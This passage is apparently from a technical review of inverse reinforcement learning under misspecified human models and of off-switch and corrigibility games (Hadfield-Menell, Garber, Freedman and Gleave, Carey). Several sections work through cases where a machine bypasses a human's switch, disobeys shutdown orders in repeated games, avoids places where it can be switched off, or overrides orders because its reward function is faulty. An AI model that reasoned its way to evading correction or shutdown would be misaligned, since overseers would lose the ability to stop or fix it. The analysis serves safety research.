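The first experiments, from 2022, used three grids of eight by four cells. A simulated person could head for a distant goal worth 3 or stop at a nearer waypoint worth 1. Lava lay along the way, and 30 per cent of moves went in an unintended direction. The robot was given everything except the value of the goal, which it estimated on a scale from 1 to 4. Some of the simulated people underestimated how often they would slip, so they headed for the goal when the waypoint was the better choice. Others were short-sighted and settled for the waypoint. The robot modelled all of them as Boltzmann-rational. In every grid, the error in its estimate rose with the divergence between the simulated person and this model, but less than proportionally.

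Hong and colleagues then used Lunar Lander, a video game in which the player steers a spacecraft onto a landing pad. Here θ was the pad's horizontal position. The simulated players either misjudged the power of their engines or had not finished learning the game. Small divergences between the human model and the player again led to small errors in the inferred θ.

Finally, the researchers recorded ten people from their own laboratory playing the game. The players tended to allow too little for gravity, and crashed before they had moved far enough sideways. The researchers trained a program to imitate them, then gave the robot a series of human models ranging from a near-perfect player to the imitation. The closer the model was to the imitation, the more accurately the robot located the pad, and no small error in the model produced a large error in the inferred goal.

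This is encouraging, but the robot had to learn only a single number and already knew that the player wanted to land on a pad, which made the task easier. It could misjudge where she was going, but it could not conclude that she wanted to crash.

### Comparing goals by how they rank plans

In *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification*, Skalse and Abate (2024) begin by rejecting squared distance as a measure of error in the inferred goal. If a woman values coffee at 10 and tea at 4, a robot that puts them at 1,000 and 400 is far off by this measure but will make the same choices as one with the right values. If she values coffee at 0.01 and tea at 0, a robot that swaps the two values is very close but will always serve the wrong drink.

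They use a measure called STARC instead, which compares how two reward functions rank all possible policies. It first removes differences that cannot affect the ranking, such as a constant added to every reward. It then scales both functions to the same size and takes half the distance between them. The result is 0 if the two functions rank every policy in the same order and 1 if the orders are opposite. Unrelated functions are about 0.5 apart.

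Suppose a woman is choosing a drink, and values coffee at 10, tea at 4 and no drink at 0. If a robot estimates these values at 9, 5 and 0, the STARC distance between its reward function and her true one is about 0.09. If it instead swaps her values for tea and no drink, the distance is about 0.40. In a given environment, the most a person can lose when a machine optimises the wrong reward function lies between two fixed multiples of this distance.

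Skalse and Abate assume that the robot knows the person's policy exactly, as in Christiano's easy goal inference problem, and give a necessary and sufficient condition for an error in the human model to be tolerable. For the Boltzmann model, the inferred reward function is guaranteed to be within a distance ε of the true one if and only if the person behaves exactly as the model predicts for someone whose reward function is within ε of hers. This has to hold for every reward function she might have. A woman who always overrates coffee a little when she chooses could meet this condition, because she acts like a Boltzmann-rational person who likes coffee slightly more.

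Many small errors fail this test. For example, two women with β = 0.5 might have opposite preferences, one valuing coffee 0.01 more than tea and the other valuing tea 0.01 more than coffee. The first would have coffee on 50.1 per cent of mornings and the second on 49.9 per cent. A tiny error in the human model is enough to mistake one woman for the other, even though the STARC distance between their reward functions is 1. Skalse and Abate prove that every human model in which behaviour changes continuously with the reward function has this weakness. Excluding very small rewards doesn't help, since each woman might value both drinks at about 100 and still prefer one by only 0.01.

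This matters very little to the women, who lose 0.01 by getting the wrong drink. STARC measures each loss relative to the most the person could have gained or lost, so it counts this as a complete failure.

### A slightly wrong discount rate

Skalse and Abate's results on discounting are more troubling. They prove that if a human model's discount factor is wrong by any amount, the inferred reward function can be about as far from the truth as an unrelated one. Many human models contain a discount factor, and estimates of how fast people discount the future vary widely.

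A small error in the human model can greatly distort the inferred goal because a reward function can contain large amounts that cancel out. Suppose a woman can have her drink at once or walk to the shop first. Take any reward function, add 990 for setting out to the shop, and subtract 1,000 for the walk home one step later. With a discount factor of 0.99, the subtraction is worth 0.99 × 1,000 = 990 when she sets out, so the two changes cancel exactly. A robot that assumes this discount factor can't tell from her behaviour which of the two functions is hers.

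If her real factor is 0.98, the subtraction is worth only 980 when she sets out. The changed function then makes the trip look 10 better than it is, as much as the coffee is worth. A robot that settled on this function and later planned for her with the correct factor could send her to the shop for no benefit. A smaller error in the discount factor could have the same effect if the cancelling amounts were larger.

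The same thing happens if the robot is wrong about how the world works. Skalse and Abate describe someone moving around a grid with a slippery floor, where a step to the right is equally likely to take her straight right, up and right, or down and right. One reward function gives 1 for each result. Another gives −1 for moving straight right and 2 for each diagonal, which also averages 1. On the slippery floor, both functions lead to the same behaviour. On a dry floor, where she always moves straight, a robot using the first function would take her right and a robot using the second would not.

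An error in β, by contrast, does no harm in their analysis, because it scales all the inferred values by the same factor and leaves the ranking of policies unchanged. This holds only if the robot sees her whole policy and β is the same for all her choices. If she is careful about coffee and careless about money, a single β will distort how much she appears to value each.

### Whether the two results conflict

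The theorems do not contradict each other, because they assume different things and measure different errors.

| | Hong and colleagues | Skalse and Abate |
|---|---|---|
| Possible goals | Values of θ, one of which fits the data best | Any set of reward functions, including all of them |
| Error in the goal | Squared distance between parameters | Difference in how reward functions rank policies |
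| What the result covers | The average over possible data | The worst case over possible reward functions |
| Slightly wrong discount factor | Bounded error, if behaviour is log-concave | Possibly a very large error |
| Wrong β | Wrong inferred values | No effect on the ranking |

Skalse and Abate object that in most real cases many reward functions fit the data equally well, and that Hong and colleagues leave it unclear when log-concavity holds. Hong and colleagues list both as limitations, and warn that relying on their bound when its conditions fail could lead to catastrophically bad inference without anyone knowing.

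Much of the disagreement over discounting comes from differences in which goals the robot could consider. In the grids of Hong and colleagues, the robot could vary only the value of the goal, so no available reward function had large rewards and penalties that nearly cancel, such as 990 and 1,000. Skalse and Abate let the robot consider every reward function, including many with such amounts. They acknowledge that theirs is a worst-case analysis, in which a single bad pair of reward functions is enough for a model to fail the test. A prior that favours simple reward functions would give little weight to one that gives a woman a reward of 990 for leaving the house and a penalty of 1,000 on the way back.

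Designers can make the inference more stable by allowing fewer goals, but they are then more likely to leave out the true one. Skalse and Abate suggest restricting the set of reward functions as one way to get around their results, but note that designers would have to be sure the restricted set still contained the true reward function. They conclude that guaranteeing accurate inference in real situations may be prohibitively difficult. They recommend checking inferred reward functions carefully and combining behaviour with other sources of evidence.

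### The cost of assuming Boltzmann-rationality

Neither theorem covers the common case in which designers know that people are biased but use the Boltzmann model anyway. Their human model has the wrong form, and the error may not be small. Chan and colleagues measured how much this distorts the inferred goal in their 2021 simulations of biased people.

The experiment used 20 small random worlds, each with ten states and two actions. Three of the states had unknown rewards, each with four possible values, which makes 64 possible reward functions. The score was the *log loss*, the negative logarithm of the probability that the robot gave to the true reward function. A robot that kept an even prior despite the evidence would score ln 64, or about 4.16. A robot that became confident of the wrong answer could do much worse. If it gave the true reward function a probability of one in a thousand,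 for example, it would score about 6.9.

When the robot knew the type and strength of a person's irrationality, seven of the eight types gave it more information after 30 steps than perfect rationality did, provided each was set to its most informative strength. Boltzmann noise was among the seven, optimism was the most informative, and loss aversion was the exception. In a second world, a slippery five-by-five grid, a rational person moved away from a hole whatever her preferences were, but an optimist risked the hole to reach the reward she valued more, which revealed her preference to the robot.

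When the robot assumed Boltzmann-rationality instead, it did far worse in both the random worlds and a driving simulation. The harm from the wrong model was much greater than the differences between biases. Chan and colleagues illustrate this with a short-sighted person in the grid, who has a reward near the bottom and another further away at the top. She plans at most four steps ahead, so she does not consider the top reward and goes to the bottom. A Boltzmann-rational person would probably do this only if the bottom reward was worth at least nearly as much as the top one. The robot therefore concludes that the top reward is not much better, although it may be worth several times as much to her.

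An approximate account of the bias removed much of the harm. In one test, the person ignored everything beyond a fixed number of steps, while the robot assumed that she discounted the future too steeply. The robot still did significantly better than with the Boltzmann model, and it also did so when the two biases were swapped. This is consistent with Skalse and Abate's results, because the robot was choosing from a short list of reward functions. It suggests that designers gain more from identifying the main kinds of bias than from measuring any one of them precisely.

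### From a wrong reward to a bad outcome

An error in the inferred reward does harm only if it changes what the machine does. The robot that estimated the difference in reward between coffee and tea at 2.20, when it was really 2.94, will still make coffee. If making coffee required an errand that lowered the woman's reward by 2.5, the robot would wrongly decide against it, and she would lose 0.44.

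The driving simulation by Chan and colleagues shows that error in the inferred reward function can be only loosely related to error in the robot's route. The robot inferred a driver's reward function from the way she merged into traffic, then used it to plan its own route. The similarity between the inferred and true functions is 1 when they weigh everything in the same proportions. The return is 1 for the best possible route and 0 for driving straight on at a constant speed.

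| Steps the driver planned ahead | Similarity of inferred and true reward | Return |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.999 | 0.939 |
| 5 | 0.940 | 0.981 |
| 7 | 0.350 | 0.856 |

The most accurate reward function did not produce the best driving, and driving based on a very inaccurate one still achieved 86 per cent of the possible return. These figures probably overstate how well the method works, because the researchers started its search from the true reward function to keep it from getting stuck.

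The same error in the inferred reward function can do more harm in a more capable machine, because the machine has more ways to act on it. Suppose a woman slightly dislikes wasting water, with a reward of −0.01 per litre, and her robot wrongly infers +0.01. In the kitchen, the robot might leave the tap running and waste ten litres, which reduces her reward by 0.1. If the same robot controlled a reservoir of a billion litres, it would empty it and reduce her reward by ten million.

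For this reason, Hong and colleagues do not try to bound the loss in outcome, because some environments will amplify any small disagreement between the true and inferred rewards, and no bound is possible without knowing where the machine will act. The STARC distance does bound the loss, but it has to be calculated for a particular environment. The two views of water rank most plans in nearly the same order in the kitchen, where the distance is close to 0, but in nearly the opposite order at the reservoir, where it is close to 1.

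### Preferences that are hard to miss

Assistance games may have very narrow safety margins. A slightly wrong human model could lead to a slightly wrong reward function, and a powerful machine acting on that function could cause a catastrophe. Rohin Shah, an alignment researcher, raises this concern but doubts that a machine would so easily infer a reward function that permits murdering people, because, he notes, there is a great deal of evidence that people do not want to be murdered.

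A calculation supports him. Suppose people who want to live take some precaution, such as looking before they cross the road, on 90 days out of 100. The designers badly underestimate this, assuming 60 days for people who want to live and 50 for people who do not care. The divergence is about 0.23, more than ten times that of the sleepy coffee drinker. Yet a robot that starts with even odds and watches someone for 100 days will typically put the odds that she wants to live at more than a million to one. The size of the error hardly matters here as long as the model is right about which group takes more precautions. The robot would reach the opposite conclusion only if its model treated looking before crossing as evidence that someone does not want to live, and made the same kind of mistake about locks, seat belts and medicine.

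Evidence of this kind covers only outcomes that people's actions affect. According to a reply to Shah, the danger is greater when a machine learns only from people's goal-directed behaviour and has to use it to rank distant futures, such as a humane utopia or mass slavery. Almost nothing a woman does in her kitchen makes either future noticeably more likely, so her behaviour is weak evidence of which she prefers.

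Perhaps some short computer program would bring about a humane utopia. A Boltzmann-rational person knows the value of every action open to her, so if she wanted a utopia, she would very probably type the program. If a robot assumes that a woman is Boltzmann-rational and sees her make coffee instead, it counts this as evidence that she does not want a utopia, when in fact she has no idea what to type. A different assumption about what she knows would remove this evidence, so the robot's ranking of such futures depends almost entirely on details of the human model that nobody can check against daily life.

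Shah agrees that the Boltzmann model would do badly if a system applied it to people's muscle movements. But he expects any realistic system to learn from what people say as well, and people can say that mass slavery would be terrible. His critic answers that words are vague, and that people can compare two possible futures only if they have the right information about them, which is hard to provide. Shah accepts that a system could not trust everything it was told, but thinks that enough work on the human model could plausibly lead to acceptable results. Ideally, he adds, people would use the system's abilities to improve that model while they could still turn the system off.

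## When an uncertain machine accepts being switched off

In *The Off-Switch Game*, Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016) gave a proof supporting Russell's expectation that an uncertain machine will let people switch it off. The game is an assistance game with a single decision. Suppose first that the robot's model of the human is correct. The human may still make mistakes, but the robot's estimate of how often she makes them is correct, and its starting probabilities for what she wants are sound.

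### Why waiting is never worse

The robot is considering an action that has utility u for the human. She knows u, while the robot has only a probability distribution over it. The robot has three options:

- It can act at once, bypassing the off switch, which yields u.
- It can switch itself off, which yields 0.
- It can tell her what it plans to do and wait. She then either lets it go ahead, which yields u, or switches it off, which yields 0.

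If she is rational, she lets the robot go ahead when u is at least 0 and switches it off when u is negative. Waiting therefore yields whichever is larger, u or 0, and its expected value is

E[max(u, 0)]

Acting is worth E[u], switching off is worth 0, and waiting is worth E[max(u, 0)]. Since max(u, 0) is never less than u or 0, its average is never less than E[u] or 0. A robot that maximises expected utility therefore never does worse by waiting.

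If the robot thinks u could be positive or negative, waiting is strictly better than acting, because the human stops the harmful actions, and strictly better than switching off, because she allows the useful ones.

Neth illustrates this with Russell's example of Rob, a software assistant deciding whether to book Alice into an expensive hotel. Rob thinks the booking's utility to her is equally likely to be anything from −40 to 60, so booking without asking is worth 10 on average. If Rob asks, there is a 60 per cent chance that she approves, and the bookings she approves are worth 30 on average. Asking is therefore worth 0.6 × 30 = 18. If the range is −10 to 90, Rob is 90 per cent sure that she would approve. Booking is then worth 40 and asking 0.9 × 45 = 40.5, so Rob should still ask, but gains only 0.5 by doing so.

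The proof works only if the human's decision depends on u. Suppose lightning decides whether the robot stays on, so that the action goes ahead with probability q whatever its utility. Waiting is then worth q × E[u], which lies between 0 and E[u] and so can't beat the better of the other two options. The robot does have a reason to leave the switch to someone who knows what she wants, because her decision depends on u.

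### When the human makes mistakes

Now suppose that u is +10 with probability p and −10 otherwise, and that the human makes the wrong decision with probability e in either case. Acting is worth

10p − 10(1 − p) = 10(2p − 1)

If the robot waits, it gains 10 when the action is good and she allows it, and loses 10 when the action is bad and she allows it by mistake. Waiting is therefore worth

10p(1 − e) − 10(1 − p)e = 10(p − e)

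When p is above 1/2, the robot would rather act than switch itself off, so the choice is between acting and waiting. Waiting is at least as good when p − e ≥ 2p − 1, which is the same as

e ≤ 1 − p

The right-hand side is the probability that the robot does harm if it acts alone, so the robot defers as long as the human's probability of being wrong is no higher than that.

| | p = 0.6 | p = 0.9 |
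|---|---|---|
| Value of acting | 2 | 8 |
| Value of waiting if she never errs | 6 | 9 |
| Value of waiting if she errs 20 per cent of the time | 4 | 7 |
| Highest error rate at which the robot waits | 40 per cent | 10 per cent |

As the robot becomes more confident, it defers only to people who make fewer mistakes. It defers to a human who errs 20 per cent of the time when its confidence p is 0.6, but not when p is 0.9, although her judgement has not changed. At p = 0.99, it defers only if she is wrong in no more than one decision in a hundred.

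If its model of the human is accurate, the robot is right to stop deferring at p = 0.9. Out of 100 proposals, 90 are good and 10 are bad. She would stop 8 of the bad ones but also 18 of the good ones, so 18 of her 26 switch presses would be mistakes. At p = 0.6, she would press the switch 44 times, and only 12 of those would be mistakes. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues likewise think it would be irresponsible for a self-driving car to show an off switch to a toddler riding alone.

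Designers might try to preserve deference by making the robot less confident than its evidence warrants. If the true p is 0.9 but the robot treats it as 0.6, it will wait for the human who errs 20 per cent of the time, and earn 7 on average instead of the 8 it would earn by acting immediately. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues found the same trade-off in calculations for a population of customers with varying preferences. More uncertainty strengthened the robot's incentive to wait, but uncertainty beyond what the evidence justified lowered the value the robot produced. The loss was greater when the robot had more actions to choose from.

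### Errors that depend on what is at stake

The rule e ≤ 1 − p assumes that the possible gain and loss are equal. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of The Off-Switch Game* (Wängberg, Böörs and colleagues, 2017) allows any distribution of u. It treats a human who errs as a rational player who sometimes has the opposite utility function, −u, so her best move is then the wrong one. This makes both players rational, as game theory requires, and the robot's decision then depends on five numbers: the probability p that the action is good, the average gain G if it is good, the average loss L if it is bad, and the human's error rate in each case.

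Let a be the probability that she stops a good action and b the probability that she allows a bad one. Acting is better than waiting exactly when

p × a × G > (1 − p) × (1 − b) × L

The left-hand side is the expected benefit lost because she stops good actions, and the right-hand side is the expected harm avoided because she stops bad ones. If G is 10, L is 50 and p is 0.9, the robot waits for her decision as long as she errs less than about 36 per cent of the time, compared with 10 per cent when L was 10. If L is 1,000, acting without permission is worse than switching off. If she also errs more than about 8 per cent of the time, the robot switches itself off without asking, because the risk that she approves a bad action is too great.

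The five numbers are enough only if the human's error rate does not vary with the size of the gain or loss, although Wängberg and colleagues present them as enough for any belief and any kind of irrationality. Suppose that half of all good actions are worth 1 and half are worth 19, and that the human wrongly stops one in five of the small ones and none of the large ones. Her error rate for good actions is 10 per cent and their average value is 10, so the formula gives a loss from her mistakes of 1 per good action, when the actual loss is 0.1.

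The Boltzmann model, which Hadfield-Menell and colleagues used for their erring human, has this pattern of errors built in. With β = 0.5, she decides wrongly less than 1 per cent of the time when the action is worth +10 or −10, but about 38 per cent of the time when it is worth +1 or −1. At p = 0.9, the robot would consult her about the important action but not the trivial one, which is roughly what most people would want from an assistant. But important decisions are often complicated, and if people make more mistakes about them than about small ones, the robot will have less reason to defer on important decisions than on small ones.

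### When each side knows something the other doesn't

In the original game the human knows everything relevant to the decision. *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (Garber, Subramani and colleagues, 2024) drops this assumption and shows that a machine may then bypass even a perfectly rational human.

In their example, a woman wants to delete some files. Her computer runs either version 1.0 or version 2.0 of its operating system, and only she knows which. Her assistant has a piece of code that works on only one of the versions, and only the assistant knows which. All four combinations are equally likely. If the assistant doesn't run the code, the payoff is 0. If it does, the payoffs are as follows:

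| | Code for version 1.0 | Code for version 2.0 |
|---|---|---|
| Her computer runs 1.0 | +3 | −5 (the computer crashes) |
| Her computer runs 2.0 | −1 (nothing happens) | +5 |

If the assistant always asks, she refuses on version 1.0, where running the code is worth (3 − 5)/2 = −1 on average, and agrees on version 2.0, where it is worth (−1 + 5)/2 = 2. The expected payoff is (−1 + 5)/4 = 1. They do better if the assistant runs the older code at once and asks only about the newer code, while she answers as before. The expected payoff is then (3 − 1 + 5)/4 = 7/4, the best they can achieve.

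She makes no mistake in this example and wants the same thing as the assistant. The assistant bypasses her because she would refuse the older code on version 1.0, where it works, and approve it on version 2.0, where it doesn't. If the assistant could tell her which code it had, she would choose correctly every time and the payoff would be 2. Garber and colleagues prove that always deferring is among the best policies when the machine can communicate everything it has observed, or when it knows nothing relevant that the human doesn't. When the human knows nothing relevant that the machine doesn't, the machine can do just as well without ever asking.

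Between these extremes, giving the human more information can reduce deference. In a second example, the computer runs version 1.0, 1.1 or 2.0, and the assistant has code A or code B. Code A is worth +1, −2 and +3 on the three versions, and code B is worth −5, +3 and +3. If the human can see only the version's first digit, the assistant does best by always asking, and the expected payoff is 1. If she can see the whole number, it does best by running code A without asking and asking only about code B, which raises the expected payoff to 4/3.

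If she sees only the first digit, she refuses on both 1.0 and 1.1, which is the right policy for code A because its −2 on 1.1 outweighs its +1 on 1.0. If she sees the whole number, she can approve code B on 1.1, where it works. But she still can't see which code she is approving, so if the assistant also asked about code A, she would refuse it on 1.0, where it helps, and approve it on 1.1, where it does harm. Garber and colleagues found similar reversals when they gave the machine less information, or let it send more messages without letting it communicate everything.

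By definition, these policies give the human the highest expected payoff. Garber and colleagues still see reason to worry about them, because the payoff function may leave out some of what she cares about. They also say it is not yet clear how often such examples arise in practice.

### Repeated decisions and costly questions

A robot that accepts being switched off in a single-round game gives up no future reward. *CIRL Corrigibility is Fragile* (Freedman and Gleave, 2022) considers a game of 100 rounds in which the robot must carry out a shutdown order itself. One available action is worth −1 each time and another is worth +1, but the robot does not know this. It proposes the bad action in the first round, and the human tells it to shut down. The robot would obey if this were the only round, but with 99 rounds left, it does better to do nothing for the rest of this round and propose the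 other action in the next, which could earn up to 99.

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues had noticed a related problem. In their game, the robot can learn about u only from the human's decision. If it had another source of information, it might disable the switch, consult that source and then decide for itself.

Freedman and Gleave fix the repeated game by giving the human a third answer, "wait", which rejects the proposal but keeps the robot running. A rational human will then order a shutdown only if the robot has nothing worthwhile left to propose, so the robot gains nothing by disobeying. But to answer correctly, she has to judge everything the robot might do later and also the action it has just proposed.

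People are also worse at judging long plans than single steps, so their error rate is likely to rise with the length of the plan. The robot could instead ask about every small step, but each question takes time and attention. If a question costs c, waiting in the example with ±10 is worth 10(p − e) − c, and the robot asks only if

e ≤ 1 − p − c/10

At p = 0.9, the machine won't ask even a person who never makes a mistake if asking lowers the payoff by more than 1. Freedman and Gleave imagine a household robot that asks whether to shut off before picking up a mug, rinsing a plate or touching a cushion. Such a robot would be safe but practically useless. A commenter on *CIRL Corrigibility is Fragile* adds that small steps are not always easier to judge. A person asked to approve the individual bits that a machine sends over the internet would have no idea what they did together.

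Freedman and Gleave are somewhat reassured that their robots, when they disregard an order to shut down, typically pause or look for more information and are unlikely to take the action the human has just rejected. A robot that stays on because the next round may bring a better proposal behaves this way, but one that gives its own judgement more weight than the human's carries out the action without asking.

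### Whether the machine has to value information

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues compare their proof to a theorem about the value of information. The statistician I. J. Good proved a well-known form of the theorem in 1967, showing that free information never lowers the expected utility of someone who then chooses the best option in light of it. Two of the assumptions that Neth questions come from this theorem.

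Good's theorem applies to agents that maximise expected utility. Some decision theories give extra weight to the worst outcomes, and an agent that follows one may refuse free information because it might be misleading. Designers might want such caution in a powerful machine, but they would then lose the guarantee that it values learning what people want. The theorem also requires the agent to be certain that it will update by Bayes' rule. Exact updating is computationally intractable in general, and a sophisticated machine might realise that it could update incorrectly. Neth points out that however small the probability of failure, there are situations in which the machine should refuse to learn.

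Even a machine that always values information may not defer. Return to the hotel whose utility is between −10 and 90, and suppose that Alice's answer is misleading with probability ε. Rob may have misheard her, or she may be lying or deceiving herself. Asking and doing as she says is worth

0.9 × (1 − ε) × 45 − 0.1 × ε × 5 = 40.5 − 41ε

Booking without asking is worth 40, so Rob stops deferring once ε exceeds about 1.2 per cent. This threshold is far below the 10 per cent in the earlier example with p = 0.9, because a bad booking here loses only 5 on average, while missing a good one loses 45.

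At ε = 2 per cent, Rob would book the hotel even after she refused. Her refusal raises the probability that she dislikes the hotel from 10 to about 84 per cent, but the small chance of a large benefit still outweighs the likely but small loss. Rob loses nothing by hearing her answer, since it can always ignore it. Learning from someone's answer is the same as letting her decide only if the answer always determines which action is best.

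Neth accepts that Rob may be right to book in this case if its prior is reasonable. Alice may then lose out on individual occasions when Rob fails to defer, but she is better off on average. However, the off-switch game was supposed to make machines safe without requiring anyone to specify people's preferences correctly. Once answers can mislead, whether the machine defers depends on its prior over those preferences, which Neth thinks is presumably just as hard to specify. He is especially concerned about irreversible actions. In one of Russell's examples, a machine has a plan to stop climate change that would permanently turn the sky orange, and a machine that was confident enough of people's approval might not ask them first.

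Neth therefore sees a dilemma for anyone who wants to prove that machines will defer. A proof needs strong assumptions that may not hold for real machines, and weaker assumptions cover more machines but prove little. Some researchers try to secure deference in other ways. *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (2025) uses an adapted version of the game by Garber and colleagues, and adds a small set of utilities to guarantee that the machine accepts correction. *The Veto Variable* (2026) describes the philosopher Elliott Thornley's proposal for a machine that has no preference between longer and shorter runs of activity, which would not need to be uncertain about its objective.

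### What uncertainty contributes and what the human contributes

In the example with ±10, subtracting the value of acting from the value of waiting gives the robot's incentive to defer when p is above 1/2:

10(1 − p) − 10e

The term 10(1 − p) comes from the robot's uncertainty about the goal. It is what the robot would gain by consulting someone who never made a mistake, and it shrinks to zero as the robot becomes certain. The term 10e is how much the human's mistakes subtract from that gain. With a 20 per cent error rate, the incentive is 4 − 2 = 2 at p = 0.6 and 1 − 2 = −1 at p = 0.9.

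The robot has a positive incentive to defer only if it is uncertain about u and her judgement is good. If her decision is no better than a coin toss, e is 1/2 and the incentive is negative for every p above 1/2. A robot that already knows u gains nothing by asking even a perfect judge, so it is indifferent between waiting and acting. Any chance that she will make a mistake then makes it prefer to act.

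Hadfield-Menell and colleagues derive a similar formula for a robot whose belief about u follows a normal distribution with mean μ and standard deviation σ. The incentive to wait is

σ² × s − |μ| × c

Here c is the probability that the human overrules the robot's best guess, and s is the average rate at which her probability of allowing the action rises with u. If lightning controlled the switch, s would be zero and the robot could only lose by waiting. The more closely her decisions follow u, the larger s tends to be, and σ² multiplies its effect. For a perfectly rational human and a mean of 10, the incentive to wait is about 0.83 when σ is 10 and about 0.04 when σ is 5. Halving σ therefore removes about 95 per cent of this incentive, and even a small error rate or the slight inconvenience of asking her can outweigh the rest.

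## What happens to correction when the model is wrong

In the cases so far, the robot's estimates of the human have been accurate, so a robot that stopped deferring to her did better on average by doing so. But people want an off switch mainly for when the designers have made a mistake and the machine is acting on it. The mistake may be in the human model, the reward space or ordinary program code. The machine then relies on the faulty part when it decides whether to accept a correction.

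### Following orders or inferring preferences

Milli and colleagues compared a robot that carries out every order with one that treats orders as evidence and does what it thinks the human wants. In each round, the human orders one of several actions, and the robot either carries it out or chooses another. The *autonomy advantage* is how much more reward the inferring robot earns than the obedient one.

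If the robot's model is right, this advantage is never negative, because the robot can always take the ordered action and disobeys only when it expects another action to be better. Milli and colleagues also prove that such a robot follows every order only if the human is perfectly rational.

Suppose a woman always prefers coffee to tea, but on two mornings out of ten she absent-mindedly orders tea. An obedient robot serves her the wrong drink on those mornings. A robot that infers her preference soon becomes almost certain that she prefers coffee, and serves it every day. It then follows only the 80 per cent of her orders that were right. A more careless person eventually gains more from such a robot, but the robot takes longer to learn what she wants because her orders are weaker evidence.

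Another woman gives the same orders for a different reason. She likes tea when she has a sore throat and coffee when she does not, and she never makes a mistake. If the inferring robot's reward functions leave out sore throats, it will treat her tea orders as slips and bring her coffee. It will then be wrong on two mornings out of ten, while the obedient robot will be right every morning.

Milli and colleagues studied this kind of error in simulation. The human's reward was a weighted sum of ten features, and they drew the weights, θ, from a standard normal distribution. Each round had ten possible actions with randomly drawn features. The simulated human was Boltzmann-rational with β = 2. Their β divides an action's value instead of multiplying it, so a higher β means more mistakes, and their 2 corresponds to 0.5 in the usual convention. The robot acted on the maximum likelihood estimate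 of θ, which is the θ that made the human's past orders most probable.

When the robot had the right features, its advantage over the obedient robot rose towards the maximum possible while its obedience fell. When it lacked some of the features the human cared about, it obeyed less often than it should have and sometimes earned less than the obedient robot. When it had superfluous features, it obeyed more often than it would have with the true model, but still earned more than the obedient robot and eventually reached the maximum advantage. Milli and colleagues conclude that designers should err on the side of too many features.

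Misjudging how rational the human is does no harm to a robot that uses the maximum likelihood estimate, because a wrong β only rescales the estimated weights. It can mislead a robot with a prior, because β determines how much an order counts against what the robot already believes. Suppose the robot is 90 per cent sure that a woman values coffee 2 more than tea and 10 per cent sure of the reverse, and she orders tea. With β = 2 in the usual convention, the probability that she prefers coffee falls to 14 per cent and the robot makes tea. With β = 0.5, it falls only to 77 per cent and the robot makes coffee. She would have to order tea three times to get it. If she in fact chooses carefully, the second robot overrides a reliable order because its designers set β too low.

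### A test for missing features

Milli and colleagues also propose a way for the robot to detect that its reward space is too small. The robot obeys the first ten orders regardless of its own estimate of the best action. For each one, it checks whether it would have chosen the ordered action if that order had been its only evidence. If its features are suitable, the maximum likelihood estimate from a single order should nearly always favor the ordered action. If it often doesn't, the robot treats its model as wrong and keeps obeying. In the simulations, a robot with this test earned more reward than one without it when features were missing, and did just as well when none were.

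The test works when no available reward function can explain an order. Suppose a robot assumes that a woman's enjoyment of coffee either rises or falls steadily with its strength. She orders medium coffee, which can never be her single favourite under that assumption. The robot fails the test and keeps making medium coffee. But it would pass with the woman who has sore throats, even if it explained some of her orders wrongly, because a tea lover would also give each order for tea.

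*Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework* (Carey, 2017) describes an error that the test can't detect for a different reason. Suppose the robot's list of actions has only one entry, "make coffee", for both decaffeinated and ordinary coffee, and the robot always responds to that entry by making ordinary coffee. The woman orders decaffeinated coffee ten times. The robot records ten orders to make coffee, finds that it predicted all of them, and goes on making ordinary coffee indefinitely. If the robot confused shutting down with some other action in the same way, it could pass the test and then ignore every order to shut down.

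### A sign error in the reward function

Carey uses a small example to show how much harm such mistakes can do. A machine chooses between a safe action worth 1 and a risky action worth 2 if θ is 0 and −50 if θ is 1. The human knows θ, while the machine initially assigns equal probability to both values. The human tells the machine which action to take, and the machine treats her order as evidence about θ.

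In one machine out of ten, a programmer has typed a plus sign for the minus sign, so the machine believes that the risky action is worth 2 + 52θ. It does not know that its reward function could be wrong. It expects the risky action to yield 2 or 54, both of which are better than 1, so it takes that action whatever she orders. If she gives the right order every time, the results are as follows:

| Reward function | θ | Probability | Action taken | True reward |
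|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | 0 | 45% | Risky | 2 |
| Correct | 1 | 45% | Safe | 1 |
| Sign error | 0 | 5% | Risky | 2 |
| Sign error | 1 | 5% | Risky | −50 |

The bottom row contributes −2.5 to the expected reward and the other three rows together contribute 1.45, for a total of −1.05. Her orders have no effect on the faulty machine, so no policy she follows can raise this total, and the machine is not worth having.

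Giving her an off switch doesn't help if the machine decides whether to obey it. Suppose she can order a shutdown, worth 0, after the machine has started on the risky action but before any harm is done. The faulty machine may correctly infer from her order that θ is 1. It then expects a reward of 54 for carrying on, so the correct inference gives it a stronger reason to ignore the order.

If the machine is hard-coded to shut down on request, the human can order the safe action every time and switch off any machine that starts the risky one. Nine machines out of ten then yield a reward of 1 and the tenth yields 0, so the expected reward is 0.9. If she uses what she knows about θ and stops a machine only when θ is 1, the expected reward rises to 1.45.

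Hard-coding works only while the machine cannot avoid situations where she can switch it off. Its model of people includes occasional wrong orders, so even if it calculates that she has no good reason to switch it off, it chooses a route on which she can't. The loss of 50 then returns. Designers could give the machine a large reward for shutting down, but then machines with the correct reward function would also shut down, and nobody would get anything useful from them. Designers could instead make the reward for shutting down equal to the reward the machine would have expected from continuing, which is called *utility indifference*. In Carey's simple version, this works if avoiding the switch slightly lowers the machine's reward, but fails if avoiding the switch slightly raises it, perhaps because the machine can use the switch's hardware for something else.

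Hadfield-Menell and colleagues proved that an uncertain robot lets a rational human switch it off, but their proof assumes that the robot's reward function and prior are correct. Carey argues that a shutdown button is for cases where such assumptions have failed, and that the theorem is "no substitute for a working shutdown button". He would prefer a small, simple module that engineers can verify separately and that works even if the prior, reward function and list of actions are all wrong. The rest of the machine must also have no incentive to remove it.

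In a comment on *CIRL Corrigibility is Fragile*, Gleave replies that any method can fail if people implement it wrongly, though some are more fragile than others. He adds that, as far as he knows, the researchers who devised assistance games never claimed that these games would ensure correction under Carey's assumptions.

### The same game with a wrong human model

The error in Carey's example is in the reward function, not in the human model. *The Veto Variable* summarises his result as a warning about wrong priors over a person's rationality or values, but in his worked cases the machine has the right prior over θ and a nearly accurate model of how people give orders. He also says that, with small changes to the example, a wrong prior would cause the same problem.

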